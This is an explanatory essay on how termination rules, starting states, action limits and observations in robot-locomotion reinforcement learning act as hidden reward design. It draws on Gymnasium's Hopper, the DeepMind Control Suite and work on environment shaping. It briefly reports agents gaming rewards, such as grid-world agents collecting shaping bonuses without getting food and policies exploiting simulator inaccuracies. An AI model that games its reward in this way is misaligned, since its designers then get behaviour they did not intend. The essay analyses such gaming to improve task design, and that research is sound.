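# How termination rules, starting states and action limits act as hidden reward design

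## What a training environment specifies besides the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Engineers use it to produce controllers for robots that walk, run, hop or handle objects. They do much of the training in simulation, where a fall damages no hardware and a computer can run many copies of the robot at once. The program that learns is called the agent, and everything it acts on, including its own simulated body, is called the environment.

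The reward is only one part of a training environment's specification. When a robot learns to run because it earns points for forward speed, the person who built the environment has also specified which pose the robot starts in, which events end an attempt, how hard the motors can push and which measurements reach the agent.

### The training loop

At each moment the simulated world is in some state, which for a robot means the position and velocity of every part of its body. The agent receives an observation, a list of numbers computed from that state. Its policy, now usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action, such as a torque for each motor. The simulator then advances by a fraction of a second, and the reward function returns a number. This cycle repeats until the episode, one attempt at the task, ends. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy to increase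 the total reward.

"More" has an exact meaning here. The agent maximises the expected value of the discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The expectation is an average over everything random in the process, including the state in which the episode happened to start.

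In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe the software library that succeeded OpenAI's 2016 Gym as a common format for training environments. They relate it to a mathematical object that has six parts besides the reward function: the states, the actions, the rule by which one state follows another, the possible observations, the function that computes an observation from a state, and the probability distribution of the initial state.

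The environment's `reset` command draws a first state from the initial-state distribution (called the reset distribution from here on) and returns the first observation. Its `step` command takes an action from the action space, the set of actions the policy can take, computes the next state, and returns the new observation and the reward.

Practice needs one more part, for which the classical object has no slot: a function that decides when an episode is over. Towers and colleagues separate two ways for that to happen. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, for instance because the robot has fallen or has finished its task. Truncation depends on the clock: the episode could have gone on, but the time limit ran out. Both stop the simulator, yet they feed different numbers into the learning. Many algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the return still to come from a state s, and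 after each step they move that estimate towards a target. If the agent earned r and arrived in state s′, the target is

- r + γV(s′) when the episode continues, or when a time limit cut it off;
- r alone when the episode terminated.

When an episode terminates, the learning algorithm counts all later reward as zero. When an episode is truncated, the algorithm estimates the reward the agent would have gone on to earn. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the best policy may cross it at a speed that would wreck the car a moment later, because nothing after the line affects the agent's return. If crossing the line only truncates the episode, the agent has a reason to drive as though the race continued, which makes it slower over the measured laps but safer at the finish.

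The classical formalism usually represents termination as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of 0 on every step. So a rule that ends the episode when the robot falls also, in effect, sets the reward for every later step to 0. The reward function and the rest of the environment are therefore less separate than they look in the code.

### The Gymnasium Hopper, number by number

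The Hopper is a standard test problem and small enough to set out in full. It is a one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, with three hinges between its torso, thigh, leg and foot, and it runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The goal is to hop forward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the current documentation for version 5 of the environment, the reward on each step is

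reward = 1 (if "healthy") + 1 × forward speed − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

The leading 1 is a survival bonus, given on every step on which the robot has not fallen. Forward speed is the torso's displacement in metres divided by the time between actions. The subtracted term penalises effort, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the commands to the three hinges. Each command must lie between −1 and 1, so the penalty can never exceed 0.003 a step. A Hopper travelling at 2 metres per second therefore receives very nearly 3 on every step.

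That completes the reward function. The rest of the specification takes up more room.

| Setting | Default | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus | 1 per healthy step | Reward function |
| Weight on forward speed | 1 | Reward function |
| Weight on effort | 0.001 | Reward function |
| Permitted torso height | above 0.7 m | Termination, and the condition for the bonus |
| Permitted torso angle | −0.2 to 0.2 rad (about 11.5° either way) | Termination, and the condition for the bonus |
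| Permitted range of everything observed except height | −100 to 100 | Termination, and the condition for the bonus |
| Starting pose | torso at 1.25 m, all other coordinates 0 | Reset distribution |
| Reset noise | uniform, up to 0.005 either way, on positions and velocities | Reset distribution |
| Command to each hinge | −1 to 1 | Action space |
| Time between actions | 4 simulator steps of 0.002 s, so 0.008 s | Action space |
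| Observation | 11 numbers, without the horizontal position | Observation |
| Time limit | 1,000 steps, so 8 s | Truncation |

The limits on height and angle define when the robot is "healthy", which is the condition for the survival bonus. They also trigger early termination, which ends an episode before the time limit because the robot has met the designer's definition of failure. Termination accounts for nearly all of the bonus a robot loses by falling. Until version 5, according to the Farama Foundation's list of changes, a bug paid the bonus on every step whether the robot was healthy or not. With early termination switched on, as it is by default, the bug added only one step's bonus per episode, because the episode ended when the robot fell.

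These limits restrict posture more than the word "fallen" suggests. An episode ends if the Hopper leans forward by 15 degrees, even if it is moving fast and in no danger of toppling. The reward's speed and effort terms do not depend on posture. The older Gym documentation, but not the simulator, had both conditions backwards, with the episode ending if the torso rose above 0.7 metres or leaned by less than 0.2 radians. That rule would end every episode at once, because the robot starts upright at 1.25 metres.

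The reset noise of 0.005 amounts to half a centimetre of height and about a third of a degree at each joint, so every episode begins in practically the same upright stance. Such narrow starts are common in locomotion benchmarks. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) describes its default starting states as nearly deterministic. Together with early termination, the narrow start removes getting up from the Hopper's task, because the robot begins on its foot and the episode ends when it goes down.

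The action range of −1 to 1 limits the policy's commands, but the robot's strength also depends on a number in a different file. Although the documentation gives the unit of the commands as newton metres, a MuJoCo body file can multiply a command by a "gear" before it becomes a torque at the joint. The body file of a two-legged walker on Hugging Face, for example, sets that gear to 100.

By default, the Hopper policy does not receive the robot's horizontal position, although the simulator tracks it and uses it to compute the speed term in the reward. The policy receives only the torso's height, four angles and six velocities. The Farama Foundation describes the omission as an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others, here for behaviour that does not depend on where the robot is. A policy without memory cannot hop differently at the third metre and the tenth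 if it cannot tell them apart.

The discount factor is also a design choice, but it is absent from the table because Gymnasium leaves it to the learning algorithm. A reimplementation of the same Hopper, MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*, keeps the constants above and adds a discount factor of 0.99. In *dm_control*, a report on the control software of the AI laboratory DeepMind, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) relate the discount factor to time with the formula γ = e^(−h/τ), where h is the time between actions and τ is the time scale over which the agent looks ahead. With h = 0.008 seconds and γ = 0.99, τ is about 0.8 seconds, so a reward one second away counts for less than a third of an immediate one. If the designer doubled the time between actions and left γ unchanged, τ would double too.

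### The same robot in the DeepMind Control Suite

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepMind's own version of Hopper, with different rules. It belongs to a set of benchmark tasks that share conventions so that their scores can be compared. No task has a single starting state, since an agent that always began in the same place could memorise a routine. Except in one textbook problem with unbounded rewards and controls, every reward lies between 0 and 1, every component of an action lies between −1 and 1, and there is no terminal state. Episodes run for 1,000 steps, so the highest possible score is 1,000. The stop at the end is a truncation, meaning that the environment signals to the algorithm to treat the episode as if it could have continued indefinitely.

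A helper function, `tolerance`, keeps the rewards between 0 and 1. It returns 1 when a quantity such as torso height is inside a target interval, and 0 when it is outside. If the designer adds a margin, the value instead decreases smoothly with distance from the interval. Any average or product of these terms also lies between 0 and 1.

The Control Suite's Hopper has four motors, compared with three in Gymnasium's, and starts in a random configuration. According to the documentation of ManiSkill, a robotics package with its own version of the task, the body may be rotated by up to half a turn in either direction, and each joint may be anywhere in its range. The Hopper comes with two tasks. In "stand" the robot earns reward for bringing its torso to a minimum height, and in "hop" it earns reward for height and forward speed.

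Both Hoppers have to stay off the ground. Gymnasium enforces this chiefly through the termination rule, and the Control Suite enforces it through the reward. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared the two in *Can we hop in general?* and pointed out that the Control Suite's reward is in effect sparser, because a Hopper that topples gets 0 and the episode continues. The Control Suite's random start also makes getting up part of the task. Although the two environments share a name and, roughly, a goal, Voelcker and colleagues found that learning algorithms rank differently in them.

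Sometimes two tasks differ only in their starting state. In the Control Suite's cart-pole, a cart slides along a track with a free-swinging pole on top. Tassa and colleagues distinguish its "balance" and "swingup" tasks by where the pole starts, which is near upright in the first and hanging down in the second. Swinging the pole up is a different skill from keeping it there, so the reset distribution, which sets the starting state, determines whether the agent must learn to swing it up.

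Tassa and colleagues warn that it is "surprisingly easy" to write a task that is harder or easier than intended, or one that an agent can solve with a strategy the designer didn't expect. They ran a variety of learning algorithms on every task and revised its design until agents could not exploit the physics and at least one algorithm solved the task correctly. A short reward function reveals little about the revisions made to the rest of the task.

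### Counting what the designer wrote

The Gymnasium Hopper environment accepts twelve arguments. Three are reward weights, and one places the camera for video. The other eight change the body, the timing of actions, the definition of failure, whether failure ends the episode, the noise at the start, and the contents of the observation. The environment also has command limits and a time limit, which are separate from these arguments. For locomotion in general, Reda and colleagues identified eight design issues worth testing: the initial-state distribution, the state representation, the control frequency, the handling of episode ends, curricula (sequences of tasks of rising difficulty), the action space, survival bonuses and torque limits. Only the survival bonus is a term in the reward.

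A count like this doesn't show that every setting acts as a hidden reward. Some settings, such as gravity, the mass of the body and the length of a time step, describe the simulated world. Others are closer to preferences. For example, a person, not physics, set 0.2 radians as the angle at which a hop no longer counts as one, and the agent will learn to stay within that limit. Still other settings may affect how quickly the agent finds a good policy without changing which policy is best. A narrow range of starting poses could be of this kind, or it could change the task, as it does for the cart-pole.

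So we can't judge whether a reward is simple from the length of its formula alone. The Hopper's reward function fits on one line, with three coefficients, but the designer's other choices fill a page, and some of those choices may be part of the reward in practice.

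## The view that simple rewards suffice in rich environments

Reward functions for locomotion tend to accumulate terms. A robot rewarded only for speed may find an ugly or fragile way to move, so its designer adds a term for posture, then one for foot clearance, and then has to balance the weights. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) proposed keeping the reward simple and making the environment more demanding. At DeepMind, they trained simulated bodies on obstacle courses with a reward based mainly on forward speed. The bodies learned to run, and also to jump, crouch and turn, which the reward had no terms for.

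### Why varied terrain might replace reward engineering

Part of the argument is that a varied environment makes early success more likely. An agent learns from success, and a clumsy walker facing a tall hurdle will almost never clear it by accident. On a course with hurdles of many heights, it clears a few low ones by chance, improves, and can then start to clear higher ones. The variety acts as a curriculum even if nobody arranges the hurdles by height.

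The argument could also explain why a small change to one term of a locomotion reward can produce a quite different gait. Heess and colleagues suspected a kind of overfitting, in which the agent settles on a peculiar solution that works only in the exact setting where it trained. On a flat floor, for instance, a gait that barely lifts the feet may earn as much as one that lifts them well. With hurdles on the floor, the shuffling gait earns far less, so the agent has a reason to drop it without the designer having to add a reward term for foot clearance.

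Researchers at DeepMind later made a much broader claim, which is harder to check than the results of the 2017 experiments. In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021), they argued that a single goal such as survival may require a wide variety of subgoals if the agent's experience is rich enough, so maximising one reward could be enough for general intelligence.

### One reward per body, many courses

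Heess and colleagues used three bodies. The planar walker has two legs and six motors and moves only in a vertical plane. The quadruped has four short legs and eight motors, and the humanoid has 21 motors. A program generated a new course for every episode, using hurdles, gaps, walls to walk around, platforms to jump onto or crouch under, and uneven ground with ramps and hills.

Their supplement gives the reward for each step:

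- Planar walker: 10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 10·[h < 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖²
- Quadruped: v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²
- Humanoid: min(v, 4) − 0.005(v² + w²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

Here v is forward speed in metres per second, w is sideways speed, y is the distance from the centre line of the track, h is the height of the torso above the feet, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands. The number n runs from 1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down. The square bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The humanoid's speed cap was usually 4.

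Heess and colleagues describe a centre-line penalty for both the quadruped and the humanoid in their main text, but the quadruped's formula has no such penalty and instead includes a small bonus for an upright torso. They explain that the rewards differ between bodies because they adapted earlier ones and did not tune them carefully. One source, *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), uses the same type of reward for its humanoid, combining forward speed, several small penalties and a constant 0.2 per step.

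The reward for a given body was the same on every course. The planar walker learned to jump over hurdles and gaps and to crouch under platforms, and by the end of training it cleared hurdles nearly as tall as itself. These skills appeared reliably across training runs with different random seeds. The quadruped, which could turn, unlike a planar body, learned to steer around walls as well as jump gaps. On courses that mixed two kinds of obstacle, it learned to distinguish the ones it had to climb from the ones it could walk around.

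The reward formulas slightly discourage crouching and swerving, which makes it more impressive that the bodies did both. A walker whose torso drops from 1.2 to 0.7 above its feet loses 0.5 points a step, as much as it would lose by slowing down by 0.05 metres per second. A humanoid two metres off the centre line loses 0.2 points a step. The bodies crouched and swerved anyway because a platform or a wall would otherwise have stopped their forward progress.

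Later experiments also support this view. In *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020), two-legged robots with passive wheels on their feet learned to skate with the same rewards that other robots had used to learn to walk. *Learning Agile Locomotion on Risky Terrains* (2023) reports that one reward can work on all its terrains in simulation, though elegant movement in the real world required slight changes to the reward for particular terrains. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) also uses a single reward for all terrain types, and most of the signal comes from terms that score success and failure at the end of an episode.

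Other groups still build terrain information into the reward. *UniPoint* (2026) adds a penalty for feet that land partly over an edge, on the grounds that falls happen too rarely and too late to be a good signal. *E-SDS* (2025) generates rewards automatically from terrain statistics.

### The curriculum and robustness experiments

Heess and colleagues tested whether the order of obstacles matters by training the planar walker on two kinds of hurdle course. One mixed high and low hurdles at random, and the other had hurdles that grew taller along the track. During training, they tested both policies on separate low-hurdle and tall-hurdle courses. The policy trained on gradually rising hurdles improved faster on both.

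To test robustness, Heess and colleagues trained planar walkers and quadrupeds either on flat ground or on hurdles, then changed the environment in ways the policy could not observe. They varied the ground's friction and slope and the strength of the motors, and covered the ground in rubble. Training on hurdles gave a notable advantage in some of these tests. The plots for both experiments show representative policies, so they give little information about variation between training runs. Heess and colleagues also put the humanoid on see-saws and pushed its torso with random forces, but they judged those results by eye, reporting "moderately large levels of robustness".

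The evidence for a curriculum effect is therefore fairly direct but thin, and the evidence for robustness is suggestive. In both cases, the reward stayed fixed and the designer's choice of courses produced the difference.

### What else Heess and colleagues specified

Besides forward speed and terrain, the experiments contain a good deal that a reader of the abstract would not guess:

- **Falling.** In the flat benchmark version of the task, episodes end early when the walker falls. For the humanoid on terrain, Heess and colleagues tried two termination rules: the episode ends when the distance between head and feet drops below 0.9 metres, or when the distance between head and ground drops below 1.1 metres.
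- **Survival.** The humanoid receives the constant 0.02 on every step.
- **Posture.** The walker pays for any departure from a torso height of 1.2 above the feet and pays 10 more points if that height drops below 0.3. It also earns more with its torso upright.
- **Direction.** The humanoid pays for leaving the centre line and for moving sideways.
- **Sight of the terrain.** The walker receives the ground height at 50 points, from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres ahead. The other bodies receive a grid that reaches 5.6 metres ahead and 4 metres to each side.
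- **The policy network.** One part receives only information about the body, such as joint angles, and another receives only information about the terrain and the task. Compared with a plain network, this split "greatly increased learning speed".

Some of these choices belong to what researchers now call environment shaping, which means changing parts of the environment to make a task easier to learn. Tassa and colleagues say Heess's early work inspired DeepMind's later locomotion library, where a task specifies how episodes start and when they terminate, as well as the reward.

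Heess and colleagues acknowledged that the humanoid's results tended to be sensitive to the termination condition, as well as to the reward, the algorithm, the exploration strategy and the initial weights of the network. Humanoids trained with identical settings but different seeds moved in very different ways, some of them "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory", though for each terrain several agents performed well and looked good. They also wrote that they "do not claim that environmental variations will be sufficient".

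### Different skills and upright posture

Readers can easily take two claims from these experiments, but the evidence for the two is very different. The first is that terrain explains why a body jumps in one place and crouches in another. The second is that a reward for forward progress explains why the body runs upright at all.

The claim about terrain holds up well. A walker has the same posture penalties and the same network on a hurdle course as on a platform course, so those settings can't explain why walkers jump on one and crouch on the other. They may still be necessary. A walker that couldn't sense a platform ahead, for example, couldn't crouch in time. The comparison is slightly weaker for the humanoid, because Heess and colleagues used two termination rules and did not report which agents trained under which.

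The claim about upright running is less well supported, because the humanoid's reward formula has no term for height or orientation. If the episode continued, a humanoid sliding on its stomach at 3 metres per second would earn about as much as one running at that speed. The termination rule prevents this by ending the episode when the head gets too close to the ground.

The survival bonus depends on termination too, much as the Gymnasium Hopper's does. The humanoid receives 0.02 per step whatever it does, so in episodes of fixed length the bonus would favour no policy over another. Heess and colleagues describe the mechanism in much the same way for their flat benchmark, where the constant reward "together with episode termination upon falling" encourages the humanoid to stay up. But when a fall ends the episode, almost all the reward the humanoid loses is for speed. At 4 metres per second,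 before penalties for effort and position, each step is worth 4 − 0.08 + 0.02 = 3.94 points, and the bonus is about half a per cent of that.

The rule also limits what a humanoid can learn from terrain. Because its head must stay above 1.1 metres, it can't learn to crawl through low openings, however many the course contains. The planar walker, not the humanoid, learned to crouch under platforms, and Heess and colleagues don't list platforms among the humanoid's courses.

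The planar walker's reward does specify posture. If the walker moves at 2 metres per second and incurs no effort penalty, it earns 20.5 points a step when upright at the target height, but would earn only about 8.8 lying flat with its torso level with its feet. The reward could therefore plausibly keep the walker on its feet without a termination rule, but only because it includes terms for height and angle, which are unrelated to forward progress.

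The humanoid might have learned to run rather than crawl under a pure speed reward, even without a termination rule. Running may be the fastest way for such a body to move, in which case a good enough learner would find it. Heess and colleagues tried two termination rules and report no training runs without one, so their experiments leave this open. DeepMind's public summary, *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments* (Heess, Merel and Wang, 2017), gives the objective as "moving forward without falling". For the humanoid, the reward function covers moving forward, but most of the "without falling" part comes from the termination rule.

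### Energy as the simple reward

A related claim is that saving energy leads to gaits, the patterns in which an animal or robot puts down its feet. Horses walk, trot and gallop as they speed up, and a long-standing explanation is that each gait uses the least energy at its own range of speeds. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a robot would find these gaits if it had to save energy. *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim for simulated bodies with up to 90 muscles.

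Fu and colleagues trained three policies for the A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms, each for a different target speed. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, moving one foot at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonal pairs of legs moving together, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet landing at about the same time. The same patterns appeared on the real robot. In simulation, each policy used less energy per metre than a conventional controller with a preset gait. The difference was large for walking (30.7 against 87.0) but small for bouncing (90.7 against 93.9).

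With v for forward speed and v* for its target, the reward on each step is

reward = −20|v − v*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04 × motor power + 20v*

The last term is a survival bonus. When the robot moves forward at or below the target speed, the bonus and the speed penalty add up to −20(v* − v) + 20v* = 20v, so the robot earns 20 points for each metre per second of speed. Without the bonus, no step could earn more than zero, and the robot would have a reason to end the episode early to avoid further penalties.

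If Fu and colleagues' energy figures are in joules, the trotting robot loses about 1.6 points a step for energy use and gains 18 for moving at the target speed. A penalty that small won't make standing still worthwhile, but it can determine which of two equally fast gaits scores higher.

Fu and colleagues removed two parts of their training setup, one at a time. Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet at high frequency at every target speed, which would risk burning out real motors. When they kept the energy term but trained on flat ground instead of gently uneven ground, all ten runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits. The first result is good evidence that the energy term matters. The second supports the argument for varied terrain, since the reward was the same in the failed runs as in the successful ones.

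They kept the other constraints, which they list in an appendix. An episode ends if the robot's height falls below 0.28 metres, if it rolls more than 0.4 radians (23 degrees), or if it pitches more than 0.2 radians, the same angle that ends an episode for Gymnasium's Hopper. The policy's actions are PD targets, desired joint angles that a proportional-derivative controller turns into torques. Each target must stay close to the robot's standing pose, within 0.15 radians for the joint that swings the leg sideways and 0.4 radians for the other two joints. Even without the energy term, then, the robot has to keep its body high and nearly level, and it can only command poses close to standing.

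These limits were identical at all three speeds, so they alone can't explain why the robot walked at one speed and bounced at another. They could still have affected which gaits were available. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot galloped for the first few seconds and then switched to bouncing. Galloping usually rocks the body more than bouncing, so the pitch limit may have favoured bouncing, but Fu and colleagues did not test this.

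Other groups have had mixed results with energy-based rewards. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, found training with Fu's type of reward unstable across different speeds. Fu and colleagues had also found that a single policy trained on all speeds at once learned only to walk and trot, and they had to start it off by having it imitate the three separate policies. Liang and colleagues divided energy by distance travelled and got one policy that walked at low speeds and trotted at higher ones. But energy alone did not make their robot move properly, so they added penalties for collisions, jerky commands and tilting. They also ended episodes if anything except a foot touched the floor.

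*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of an energy penalty against a termination rule. Its reward has only two parts, one for following a commanded velocity and one that penalises motor power. A probabilistic termination rule covers limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, changes in command and body tilt. The further the robot exceeds a limit, the more the algorithm discounts the reward for that step and all later steps, as though the episode had probably ended. The researchers removed one component at a time and measured the cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance covered.

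| Training set-up | Cost of transport | Steps that break a limit (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy penalty and termination limits | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| Termination limits, no energy penalty | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| Energy penalty, limits as reward penalties | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Energy penalty, no limits | 1.53 | 53.4% |

The energy penalty turned a wasteful bounding gait into a trot, much as Fu and colleagues would predict. But with the limits gone, the robot used more energy than it did with no energy penalty, because the policy exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. The energy penalty produced an economical gait only when the termination rule had already restricted the robot's movements. Moving the limits into the reward kept most of the benefit, though that result comes from three training runs, compared with twelve for the others, and only one of the three penalty weights tested gave a stable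 trot. Kordos and colleagues' robot also trotted at every speed, so an energy penalty doesn't guarantee the sequence of gaits seen in horses.

Animals and robots may change gait mainly to avoid falling rather than to save energy, as Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024) propose in *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*. They trained a four-legged robot to cross a row of gaps and found that it switched from a trot to a pronk, a jump off all four feet at once. They compared energy use, peak forces and several indicators of how close the robot was to falling, and only the fall indicators improved with the change of gait both on flat ground and over gaps. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) found that the trot was the most energy-efficient of eleven gaits in only about a quarter of the combinations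 of speed and terrain.

If Shafiee and colleagues are right, Fu's ablations omit the most important comparison. The termination limits and the survival bonus create the pressure to avoid falls in Fu's environment, and both stayed in place when the energy term was removed.

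## The view that design effort has moved from the reward to the environment

An engineer who wants a new robot to walk has to set limits like Fu and colleagues' limits on height and tilt, and choose starting poses, commands and observations. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, argue that this work, rather than the learning algorithm, is the main bottleneck in applying reinforcement learning to robots. They call it environment shaping and include reward design in it. They say most practitioners adjust the environment, not the algorithm, until they get the controller they want.

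Park and colleagues base part of their argument on how little the algorithm varies between tasks. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose learning algorithm, has trained robots to cross rough ground, turn objects in a hand and race drones. IsaacGymEnvs, a suite of simulated robot tasks, uses simple networks and ready-made algorithms in their default configurations. If one algorithm handles such different tasks with so little adjustment, engineers must be adapting something else to each task. This is good evidence that the environment needs adapting, but weaker evidence about how engineers spend their time, because Park and colleagues give examples and don't count hours.

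### Modelling a task and shaping it

Park and colleagues separate two jobs that usually end up in the same code. Modelling means building a simulation of the situation the robot will face. For a robot that unloads dishwashers, an engineer would import the robot, a dishwasher and some dishes, and put them in plausible positions. Shaping means changing that simulation so that an algorithm can learn in it. The engineer might reward the robot for moving its hand closer to a plate, because a robot moving at random would almost never put a plate away.

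Modelling produces a set of reference environments, E_ref, and a separate set of test environments, E_test, which the engineer holds back for evaluation. The test environments come with a task specification r, which measures what the engineer actually wants. A shaped environment is a modified reference environment,

E_shaped = f(E_ref)

where f stands for all the changes the engineer makes to improve learning. If J(π; E) is the return that policy π earns in environment E, the whole problem has two levels:

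- Outer loop: choose the f that maximises J(π*; E_test).
- Inner loop: find the policy π* that maximises J(π; E_shaped).

The learning algorithm runs the inner loop, and a person usually runs the outer loop by training a policy, testing it, changing f and training again.

The policy learns in one environment and is scored in a separate test environment, which guards against shaping that distorts the task. Suppose a designer ends every training episode in which the robot's torso dips, and the robot learns a stiff gait that follows speed commands badly. The test environment doesn't have the torso rule, so the stiff gait scores poorly there, which gives the designer a reason to loosen the rule.

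This safeguard is only as good as r, and Park and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined the task. An engineer may dislike a gait that scores well under r, perhaps because it looks dangerous, and add a termination rule to get rid of it. The rule encodes a preference that r leaves out, so the engineer has changed the goal without changing the reward function.

### Benchmarks that come already shaped

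Park and colleagues complain that IsaacGymEnvs and similar benchmark suites provide environments that are already fully shaped, which leaves out most of the problem if shaping is most of the work. They describe what each part of an environment would look like with little or no engineering, to show how much the suites' designers had done.

| Part of the environment | Unshaped version | Example of shaping |
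|---|---|---|
| Actions | The policy's output goes straight to the motors as torque | A four-legged robot, Anymal, receives PD targets |
| Observations | The entire state of the simulator | Anymal's policy receives selected, rescaled quantities, some of them measured from the robot's own frame |
| Reward | The true objective, even if the agent rarely achieves it | Extra reward for progress towards the goal |
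| Starting state | One default pose | A robot starts on a flat patch and walks off it onto rough ground |
| Goal | The final target | Speed commands start low and rise during training |
| Termination | Never, or only at a time limit | The humanoid's episode ends when its torso drops below a set height |

When Park and colleagues replaced the shaped versions one at a time with unshaped ones, performance fell in most cases. They conclude that researchers should test algorithms on unshaped environments, because an algorithm that succeeds there would not need an engineer to prepare each new task.

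They also found that the parts of an environment depend on one another. They let a search improve an environment by changing one part at a time, such as the observations or the reward, with the human designers' version as one of the options. In all three environments they studied, there were combinations where the search would get stuck because no single change helped, although changing two to four parts together would have. This makes it hard to credit a result to the reward alone, because the same reward may work with one set of observations and fail with another.

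Efforts to automate shaping had mostly focused on rewards. Eureka, one such program, uses a language model to write reward functions, trains a policy with each, and gives the best one back to the model for another round. Park and colleagues used it with GPT-4 to design other parts of the Anymal environment as well. On their measure of how closely the robot followed its commands, the human design scored 0.973. Eureka did about as well when it designed only the reward (0.986), only the observations (0.967) or only the actions (0.982). When it designed the reward and the observations together, the score fell to 0.196, and when it designed all three, GPT-4 failed to write working code. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these results may reflect GPT-4's limits more than the difficulty of the problem.

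Among more recent papers, *E-SDS* still automates only the reward, while *Agent^2* (2025) uses a language model to design the observation and action spaces as well. *E-SDS* reports cutting a humanoid's speed-tracking error by 52% to 83% compared with a hand-engineered baseline.

### Where the term comes from

Researchers used the word "shaping" for changes outside the reward long before 2024. Randløv (2000) used it in the title *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) combined easier tasks with extra rewards by having an agent practise on a series of easy tasks and learn from them how to reward itself on harder ones. In *shaping the reward landscape without shaping the reward*, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems changed the effective weight of a one-legged hopping robot and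 compared this to fitting training wheels.

Park and colleagues took the term "environment shaping" from *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) and widened it. Co-Reyes and colleagues used it to mean changing the starting states or dynamics of the training environment as an alternative to changing the reward. *Environment Shaping In Reinforcement Learning Using State Abstraction* draws a similar contrast, on the grounds that changing rewards alone is sometimes not enough. Park and colleagues also cite the 2020 paper for the benefits of early termination, but Co-Reyes and colleagues did not test rules that end an episode on failure. They were mainly interested in agents that live one long life without resets.

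Their experiments took place in small simulated worlds, four of them grids in which an agent had to complete a sequence of steps. In the hunting task, the agent had to pick up an axe and then catch a deer, and it earned 100 points each time it did so. With environment shaping, the world also started with easy deer that walked towards the agent. Once the agent had eaten those, only deer that ran away remained, so the task became harder without anyone intervening.

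Co-Reyes and colleagues compared this with two ways of adding to the reward. The first subtracted 0.01 points for each unit of distance to the next object the agent needed and gave 1 point for picking the object up. The second gave 1 point the first time the agent handled an object and subtracted 100 points for dropping it. They trained each agent with ten random seeds and tested it in 100 worlds without shaping, so agents trained with easy deer had none in the test.

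Agents trained with environment shaping did better on all the tasks, most clearly on hunting and on a factory task in which the agent had to combine wood and metal. In the hunting task, an agent with the distance reward walked to the axe and then to the deer, but did nothing with either. An agent with the one-time reward picked up the axe and stood still for the rest of the episode. Both had found ways to earn the extra reward, or avoid losing it, without getting food.

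Co-Reyes and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why shaping the environment helps. Suppose a task has k stages of H steps each, and the agent chooses among A actions at each step. An agent acting at random has to get all kH steps right, so the difficulty grows roughly as A^(kH). If the environment lets the agent learn one stage at a time, the difficulty is closer to k·A^H. With six actions and three stages of three steps, the difficulty falls from about 10 million to 648. The measured effect was much smaller. In the factory task, a random agent took 908 steps on average to earn its first reward in the ordinary world and 407 in the shaped one, with wide variation in both.

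These results show that environment shaping can teach an agent a task without leaving it dependent on the shaping, but not that it beats reward shaping in general. The comparison involved two hand-written rewards, and one of them penalised dropping objects in worlds where the agent combines materials by dropping one onto another. Neither was potential-based, a form of reward shaping designed to leave the best policy unchanged. The experiments also took place in grid worlds, which are very different from controlling a robot with twelve motors.

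### Environment choices as inductive biases

Reda and colleagues took up the question for locomotion in the same year. They suggest that many environment choices, such as the survival bonus and the action space, are a form of inductive bias. They compare these choices to the reflexes and the nerve circuits for rhythmic movement that animals are born with. These limit the situations an animal gets into and give it a convenient set of commands, which may be part of why animals learn to walk so efficiently.

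They came to the subject from computer animation, where a person starts with an idea of how a character should move and must turn it into an environment. Researchers who work with benchmarks are given the environment, so they rarely have to make these design decisions.

Reda and colleagues used TD3 for most of their experiments. This algorithm trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate the return from those actions. They trained standard characters, including a hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, in the physics simulator PyBullet. They changed one design choice at a time, ran every experiment with the same ten random seeds and averaged the results. The discount factor was 0.99. For a few questions, such as the effect of torque limits, they relied on results published by others. They caution that their characters are fairly simple and that other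 algorithms may respond differently.

"Inductive bias" is a useful label, but it covers both choices that only speed up the search and choices that change which policy is best. A lower control frequency, for example, might only speed up the search, or it might rule out movements that need quick corrections.

### The reply that these choices describe the task

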